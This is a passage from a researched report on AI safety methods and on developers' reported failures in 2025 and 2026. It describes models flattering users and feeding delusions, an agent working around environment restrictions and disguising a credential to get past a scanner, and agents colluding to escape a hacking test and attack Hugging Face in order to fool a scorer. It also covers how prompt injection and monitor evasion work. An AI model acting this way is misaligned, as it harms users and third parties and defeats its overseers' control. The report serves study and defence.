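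The models were small by current standards, and the test measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering also works only if someone can identify the dangerous documents, and it can't do much about an agent's willingness to cancel a stranger's booking. Where filtering does apply, there is a clear case for deciding early, because a developer who wants to remove the knowledge thoroughly later may have to retrain the model from scratch. OpenAI had a similar problem with the toxic text left in GPT-3's training data.

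### Keeping commands apart from data

An agent that reads email is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides text in an email or web page and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a since-patched flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose private data without the user clicking anything.

The weakness arises because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email together, as the same kind of tokens. Lecture slides from UT Austin compare this to SQL injection, an older flaw in which databases run text from a website's visitors as commands. The standard fix is to send commands and data to the database separately, so programmers no longer have to recognise hostile text.

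Debenedetti and colleagues applied the same idea to agents in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The other extracts information from emails and documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and who may see it, and checks a set of rules before each action.

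Suppose the user asks the agent to send Monday's meeting notes to Bob, at the address in his last email. The first model writes a program that finds the notes and the email, extracts the address and sends the message. Text in the notes can't add a step because the program is written before the notes are opened. Hostile text might still cause the second model to extract the wrong address. A rule can deal with that, for example by letting the software send the notes only to people who already have permission to read them.

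This protects the agent's actions, but not everything it tells its user, since a dishonest email can still lead to a false summary. Hostile text may also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the program pays an invoice only when it is overdue, a false date on the invoice can trigger the payment.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hostile text planted in the data. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Some tasks don't fit the design, such as a request to do whatever the landlord's email says, because nobody can write the program without first reading the email.

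A newer test shows how such a design can fail when developers combine several agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built teams in which a coordinating agent gives tasks to specialists. The coordinator might copy text from a database into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats those instructions as coming from its user, so text that the coordinator had handled as data becomes a command. The team can therefore break the rules even when each agent follows them. The researchers fixed this by giving agents a separate channel for data and making the software reject any instruction that contains a tool's output.

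The table shows how often attacks succeeded, in percent, over 949 attempts on each model in each setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

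None of the 949 attempts succeeded, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that the true success rate for those attacks is probably below about 0.3 percent. The design is better evidence of security because, if the software works as intended, hostile text never reaches the model that writes the plan, however it is worded.

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channels reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced it by 13.4 points and the separate channels by 0.85. Stronger models probably lose less because they are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. If that trend continues, this loss, the main practical objection to the design, will shrink as models improve.

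Because the plan is a program, other software can check it before the agent does anything. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a simplified diagram of every path it could take and tests the diagram against rules. For example, a rule might forbid a security team's agent from disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path, and the planning model can add the missing approval step. The diagram includes some paths that could never happen, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

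### Finding and patching attacks

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. This model tries an attack in a simulator, sees how the agent would reason and act, and revises it. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an attack made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent to resist the attacks that worked, improves the safeguards around it, and repeats the process.

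This is a cycle of failure and repair, but many of the failures happen inside the company, where they hurt nobody. The approach has worked well. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later attacker that succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of test scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. OpenAI then used this attacker to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against only 0.05 percent of the attacker's direct attacks, which come through the user's own messages.

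Hostile text in emails and web pages was harder to resist, and succeeded 2.94 to 3.77 percent of the time against the GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that resistance to these attacks had risen from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, which means the failure rate fell about 18-fold in one generation of models. OpenAI also found that the training for GPT-5.6 hadn't reduced the model's ordinary abilities. CaMeL, by contrast, makes agents less useful.

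The rates for CaMeL and for Astra come from different attacks, so they don't show which defence is stronger. Someone who sends 1,000 hostile emails to an agent that fails 0.21 percent of the time can expect about two to work, and if the attempts are independent, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will. Sending more emails doesn't help against a design that rules out that kind of attack. Real attackers may be less skilled than OpenAI's, but they may also think of something OpenAI never tried. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading much into GPT-5.5's perfect score in their own test, because attackers who adapted to the defences in a large trial found some way through every leading model.

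OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder called the comparison misleading. It is at least incomplete, because engineers can change how an agent receives its instructions but can't redesign the people who fall for scams.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards designing safety in first. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) concedes that developers can't rely on filtering alone, because spotting a well-made deception is as hard as spotting a lie. It recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do, much as a shop limits the refunds a clerk can give. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a separate check either asks the user or blocks the message.

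In June 2026 OpenAI went further for some users by adding a Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, reports that it switches off live browsing, agent mode and deep research. These are some of the product's most useful features. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*, describes the mode as meant for the small set of users who might need it. Everyone else gets a more useful agent but takes on more of the risk. This tradeoff is reasonable when a person reads a draft before sending it, but much less so when the agent can move money or delete files.

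### Arguing that the whole system is safe

A safety case brings such evidence together. Its author states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For the medical practice, the main claim might be that the agent won't cause patients to miss urgent care. Tests could support the smaller claim that the agent recognises most urgent messages, and a supervised trial could support the claim that a nurse soon sees the ones it misses. The booking system's code could support a third claim, that the agent can't cancel an appointment without the patient's confirmation. A reviewer can accept the code as evidence and still reject the case because the trial included only one night shift.

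*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it wouldn't try, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, so a safety case for Astra has to rely on controls or on the model's good behaviour. The argument from controls has weaknesses too, since OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

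A long safety case can look more convincing than it is. If it depends on five independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77 percent. People may also write a safety case to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that it had missed the danger, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

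Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of reassurance. Independent reviewers would help for the same reason, provided they can see the evidence and have the authority to delay the release.

### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed that developers of high-risk systems supply a quantitative safety guarantee rather than just an argument. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

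Take an AI controller for an insulin pump. The world model consists of equations for how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar, with a range for everything uncertain. The specification might limit the risk of blood sugar falling below 3.9 millimoles per litre, a common definition of low blood sugar. The verifier has to show that

P(blood sugar falls below 3.9 | controller, w) ≤ ε for every w in W

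Here w is one possible version of the patient and the circumstances, W is the set of all versions the model covers, and ε is the risk people have agreed to accept, such as one in a million per day. Nobody has to understand the neural network that suggests the doses, because the verifier can check each dose before the pump delivers it.

The specification in this example omits high blood sugar, so a controller that never gives insulin would satisfy it and kill the patient. Engineers would quickly notice this error, but they would find it much harder to write a formula for good medical advice or for an acceptable effect on politics.

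The proof also applies only to the world the model describes. If the sensor comes loose, or the patient has an illness the equations leave out, the pump may give a dangerous dose even though the proof is valid. Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that strong proofs about AI's effects on the physical world aren't realistic in the near term.

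Software engineers have already faced a smaller version of the problem. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three programs that researchers had proved correct and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from faulty specifications and checking tools and from wrong assumptions about the surrounding software. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

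The proven parts held up, so these results also show how much a proof can achieve. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI add that a world model can be conservative without being complete. If the equations allow for a wide range of patients, the proof covers them all, and the pump can sound an alarm and switch to a simple backup when a reading falls outside that range. They would start with narrow uses such as this one, where the science is good. Because the developer has to write down the assumptions, outsiders can look for false ones.

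Another serious objection used to be the amount of work a proof took. When researchers verified seL4, the core of a small operating system, in 2009, they needed about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. By 2026, AI systems could write long proofs in days or weeks. Engineers don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small, well-understood program can check each step. These advances make it much more realistic to verify the harness around an agent, or the software that runs CaMeL's plans, or the rule that protects patients' appointments.

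Making proofs easier to produce doesn't show whether the equations fit a feverish patient, or whether a specification describes what people want. All 16 of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found could have remained even if the proofs had been much easier to produce. AI can also draft specifications, but someone must read them carefully, and there will be many more to read. Engineers still lack a specification worth proving for a chatbot that answers any question.

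### Scientist AI

No one can write equations for everything a general agent might do, so Bengio and colleagues propose training an AI to make the predictions. They describe the design, Scientist AI, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Its central model, the Predictor, estimates how likely things are and has no goals of its own. Lu and Bengio would use it as one of the checks on an agent's proposed actions.

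Suppose an agent proposes to install a software patch at a hospital. The Predictor separately estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. If people have set the limit for interrupting a service at 0.1 percent and the Predictor's estimate is 2 percent, the surrounding software blocks the patch or refers the decision to a person.

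Two features of the Predictor's training should keep it honest. One is that its reward doesn't depend on what happens after somebody reads a prediction, which is meant to remove any incentive to influence events. A forecaster who is paid whenever a forecast comes true could announce that a bank will fail, and customers rushing to withdraw their money could then make it fail.

The other concerns how the training data presents what people write. If a company states that its product is safe, the data records that the company made the statement on a certain date. The Predictor separately assesses whether the product is safe, using all the evidence. Lu and Bengio hope this will also stop the model from picking up human drives by imitating human writing, which may explain some misbehaviour in current models.

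Critics can reply that a predictor attached to an agent is still part of an agent. If the agent keeps revising a rejected plan until the Predictor accepts it, the agent is in effect searching for the Predictor's mistakes. The harness could limit the number of revisions and treat repeated rejections as a warning, though this would also stop some harmless plans. Training a model with an objective that rewards honesty also doesn't guarantee that it will be honest, as Wentworth argued about corrigibility. Developers would have to test the Predictor on questions with known answers, and few such questions exist for the catastrophes that matter most.

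Bengio's case doesn't require the Predictor to be perfect. Because it is trained differently from the agent it supervises, it should make somewhat different mistakes, whereas a second ordinary language model might make similar ones. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of an interview, he expects Scientist AI to serve first as an independent guardrail and later as the basis for agents, without a loss of capability. That last claim matters because companies are reluctant to adopt a safer design that performs worse, and it still needs to be demonstrated at the scale of the leading models.

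The Predictor would also need evidence about how actions turn out. To estimate whether a patch will disrupt a hospital, it would have to learn from earlier patches, including some that caused disruptions. Lu and Bengio want developers and governments to record failures and near misses in a common format, because no single company or country sees enough of them to identify every new risk.

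## Failures of 2025 and 2026 and what their developers changed

Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually full accounts of several of their own failures. Outsiders can use these accounts to check who noticed each failure, whether the company found the cause, who got hurt, and whether the fix came in time and lasted. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies, which chose what to publish.

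### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with an updated version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version agreed with users far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

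The GPT-4o update had passed OpenAI's checks. It did well on tests of mathematics, coding and general conversation, and the small number of users who tried it for OpenAI seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mainly with malicious users and questions about subjects such as suicide and health. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

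Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company relied on its figures rather than their impressions, and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's trial was a small staged release. It failed because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people like flattery. Testing with ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same misleading result.

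As far as OpenAI could tell, the cause was the kind of training problem that Wentworth had described in 2022. The company had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

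OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. This fast response was possible only because OpenAI still controlled the weights.

The company also changed how it decides on releases, since its decision to release the model had been wrong. It now tests for sycophancy, and it promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if users like the model and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It planned to try some versions on volunteers first, and to announce small updates as well as big ones.

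The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored in the rollback could also feed people's delusions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the episode in light of a June 2025 New York Times article about people who had lost touch with reality while talking to chatbots. In May, after the rollback, one of them, an accountant in Manhattan, began discussing with ChatGPT whether he was living in a simulation. According to the article, ChatGPT told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine.

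In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by then, and even at 500 million that would be roughly 350,000 people. Nobody can tell from this number how many of them the chatbot had made worse, since some would have been ill anyway. OpenAI noticed the problem with the April update within days because millions of people experienced the same sudden change on the same weekend. Harm that develops slowly in a few people is much harder to notice, especially when they like the replies and press thumbs-up.

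Users' affection for the model also made it harder to replace. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, and it didn't retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. Collingridge had worried that companies and customers would come to depend on a technology before anyone understood its harms, and with GPT-4o this happened in little more than a year.

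### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since developed a test that might have caught the flattery before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes details that identify the user, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders then count how often the new replies misbehave and look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. For example, if a user once asked ChatGPT whether to leave a steady job for an untested business idea, OpenAI can give the new model the same conversation up to that question and see whether it just encourages the user.

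OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 models, held between August 2025 and March 2026, and estimated the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. For GPT-5.4, it recorded its predictions before release and checked them afterwards. Across all models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. If a model lied about its tools in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical prediction might have been 15 or just under 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times as large.

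A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know what will get worse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the GPT-5.4 predictions got the direction of change right 92 percent of the time for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Tests that replay conversations are also harder for a model to detect, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all the tasks in some traditional benchmarks.

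The method is much weaker for rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A service that answers 40 million questions a day would produce 200 failures a day at that rate. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a run of a million replays has only about a 10 percent chance of including it.

OpenAI also replays only one reply at a time, and the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. So the test can't show where the new model would have led someone over several weeks, which is how the accountant got into trouble. It also can't show what people will ask once a better model gives them new ideas.

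The flattery of April 2025 was common enough for this method to find, if somebody told the graders to look for it or the open-ended search picked it up. OpenAI reports one case that, in hindsight, the open-ended search would have found. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search.

This test runs before release but depends on records from earlier releases, so a developer that had never released anything couldn't run it. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records, but they can come fairly close to its accuracy without them. Predictions based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own recent data.

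OpenAI has extended the method to agents, which is harder because an agent acts on files and websites that keep changing. The company took 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents and had a second language model imitate the tools, so that the agent under test couldn't affect any real systems. Another model, asked to tell the imitated sessions from real ones, did hardly better than chance.

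### The model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model it had trained to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model also did things that none of the company's tests had looked for.

In one case OpenAI was internally testing the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for submissions on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions on their test environment stopped them from submitting there. This model spent an hour looking for a way around the restrictions,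 found one, and submitted its entry publicly. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the idea, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The disclosure did no harm, but if the entry had contained a secret, OpenAI couldn't have taken it back.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and carried on. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each step looked acceptable by itself.

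OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It had found that the model tended to lose track of its instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that checks the whole session rather than single actions and can pause the work until a person reviews it.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI put the model back into a small set of the situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, though OpenAI published no counts, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One command they missed would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop in its workspace. The damage would have stayed inside that workspace, but the command failed only because it took too long.

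This case comes closest to meeting all four conditions for learning from failure. OpenAI saw the failures while few people were using the model, traced them well enough to act, suffered little damage and made repairs before it restored access. Over the next several weeks, it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards, but it had installed the safeguards only for ordinary internal use.

### The Hugging Face break-in

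On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published that account, its staff found evidence that agents in one of its tests had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well OpenAI's models could hack. The agents had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

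The first signs appeared about eight weeks earlier. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents taking the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
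| 4–6 July | Heavy activity by the agents brought down a shared service | Staff rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was safe |
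| 19–20 July | A security tool raised an alarm about OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to the attack |

When OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, it had repaired everything its responders had found, but its agents were back on the internet within a day. The Comet's engineers had done much the same between its two crashes, without knowing the cause of the first. Some people at OpenAI, however, had seen the more serious problem in May, which was that agents were working together and getting out. The leaders handling the July outage didn't know this, and OpenAI didn't act on it until the agents attacked its own systems.

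OpenAI already had safeguards that might have stopped the attack, but it had turned them off for the test. In its public products, it instructs models to stay within bounds, has a second model review risky actions and blocks dangerous requests. In later experiments, an agent with the instructions and controlling software from a public product was over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task.

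There was a good reason to turn off some of the safeguards, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to. But this doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the tests, since monitoring doesn't change a model's abilities. OpenAI already had software that reads the reasoning its agents write down as they work and looks for signs of trouble. It covered most of the company's internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these tests.

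OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this attack, and the improved monitoring may still miss a different one.

OpenAI learned some of the reasons the agents did this. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In training, models had sometimes earned rewards after getting round a restriction, and this behaviour had become more common as training went on. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to cooperate had led some of them to do so even when it didn't want them to.

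The attack didn't help the agents. They had already found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected OpenAI's automated scorer to check how they had got the answers, which it didn't do. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the check they expected.

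About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Some refused, and a few argued against particular tactics. No customer had access to the most capable model involved, but the test was still large because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Limiting the number of users offers little protection when a handful of researchers can start thousands of agents.

### What OpenAI changed

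OpenAI stopped the tests, and on 25 July it stopped all use and training of the model that had led the attack. It announced further changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly and requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

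Under new alarm rules, the system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something serious. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In June, the on-call staff had let the test continue although they knew agents were misusing a shared service. OpenAI is also working out which behaviour staff must report, to whom, and who can approve a restart.

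An hour would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took days, but it may be too slow for faster agents. OpenAI wants to automate shutdowns for the most serious cases.

The pause was only partly a response to the attack. OpenAI had also found signs that Astra, its next model, might be dangerously good at hacking, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Astra did reach the "Critical" level, so OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well as before release.

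It is too early to say whether the fixes will work. The stricter isolation should help regardless of what an agent is trying to do. Monitoring is less certain to help, because Astra sometimes evaded it in tests. The training changes are the hardest to judge, because OpenAI has to reward agents for admitting that a task is impossible without teaching them to give up on hard ones.

Outsiders know less about OpenAI's decisions than about its agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and looked mostly at one week in July. Their review did not cover the company's response or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.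 Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents. Platformer notes that OpenAI didn't have to publish this much detail at all. Nobody outside the company has explained why the tests continued after 27 June.

### Anthropic's search through its own records

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

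When Anthropic went back through 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents, spread over six runs, that nobody had noticed at the time, TechSpot reports. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one of the six. By September the company had scanned 481 million transcripts and raised the count to four, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Complete records and automated searches can therefore reveal failures that nobody reported, but only after the damage has happened. Checking before the tests whether the machines were online would have been much easier.

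The false instructions don't fully excuse the models. Lu and Bengio report that an older model continued after concluding that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. When Anthropic edited the record of one attack to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, its model Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope. Its models had stuck to the exercise, hadn't worked together and hadn't tried to hide what they did.

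By the end of August Anthropic had built a classifier, a program that watches for a model trying to escape from a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's rule, by contrast, allows up to an hour before anyone has to stop the work. Anthropic also searched its recent tests and found several badly configured environments that models had taken advantage of, though without breaking into anything outside them.

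A classifier that looks for escapes might miss a model that misuses internet access it was given. Lu and Bengio describe a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access. One agent submitted malicious code to a real public project and invented online identities to fake support for the change.

### Whether the cycle worked

OpenAI thinks its experience with the long-running model "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It later called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and by November Altman was citing the summer's break-ins to defend learning from reality. This argument has some merit. The two companies found faults, published much of what they learned and changed how they work. Some of the faults were also hard to foresee. OpenAI's technical report describes the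 attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorised attack together, and a hazard analysis written a year earlier could easily have missed that possibility.

Lu and Bengio see a lack of safety by design in the same events. The test environments weren't isolated well enough, agents had more access than they needed, and monitoring didn't detect trouble early enough for anyone to intervene. Much of the advice for preventing such failures is old. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 that each program get only the permissions it needs, yet many of OpenAI's test sessions shared one login to one service. The danger had also been made public. In May 2026, METR published 44 cases from four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder reports. Some of those agents had escaped from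 test environments.

The two readings can be compared by asking whether the company needed the failure in order to think of the repair.

| Repair | Could the company have made it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Test new versions for flattery | Yes. OpenAI's own rules already discouraged flattery |
| Monitor agents during hacking tests | Yes. OpenAI already monitored many agents elsewhere |
| Pause a test when nobody can explain an alarm | Yes |
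| Make sure that a test machine is offline | Yes |
| Judge whole sessions instead of single actions | Partly. Earlier models gave up sooner, so it mattered less |
| Train agents to distrust instructions from other agents | Partly. Hostile instructions were a known danger, but agents recruiting one another on this scale was new |

The failures taught the companies most about the last two, but the fixes they could have made beforehand would probably have prevented more of the harm. Lu and Bengio therefore have the stronger argument for the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins. Nobody had to foresee that agents would leave each other messages, because OpenAI had already decided that agents in these tests must not reach the internet. It needed a second barrier to enforce that decision and someone to notice when it failed.

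OpenAI could fairly answer that this is easy to say in hindsight. Security staff see many false alarms, and monitoring everything is expensive. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, and the agents still got out through flaws that nobody knew about, so better design wouldn't have made the alarms unnecessary. The long-running model is also good evidence for OpenAI's side, because a few weeks of limited use uncovered problems that its tests had missed, with almost no harm to anyone else.

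The attack did harm Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to take part in a test. Its own staff detected the attack and stopped it, with help from their AI agents, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that closely watching what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences and for the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI has since published many of the details and given Hugging Face special access to its models for defence.

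Developers have more reason to prevent harm if they must pay for it, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model of a regulator that charges developers for harm. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If OpenAI had also expected to pay $100 million to each company its agents attacked, it would have had a much stronger reason to monitor the tests in May.

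## What laws require before release and after it

Most new AI laws specify what a developer must show before it sells a system, and what it must monitor, repair and report afterwards. A law can instead make a developer pay for harm, as Delangue wanted OpenAI to do. As of December 2026, the European Union (EU) has the most detailed rules for both before and after sale, though it has postponed many of them. California has a much shorter law in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

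### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places almost no requirements on most others. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. Examples in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, include sorting job applications, scoring exams and assisting in robotic surgery.

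*Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, requires the company that develops such a system and puts it on sale (the provider) to identify its known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. The provider must remove risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it can't remove, and then give users information and, where needed, training. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance. This requirement gives safety tests the stopping point that Clark complained in 1980 they lacked. But until official standards exist, the provider largely chooses its own thresholds and may choose easy ones.

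The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses, including hiring and exams, the provider does this without an outside body. Outside bodies examine some systems that identify people by their faces or bodies, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A provider that later changes the system substantially has to repeat the assessment. Changes it planned and documented in the first assessment don't require a new one, so a developer who relies on fixing systems after release can get some updates covered in advance.

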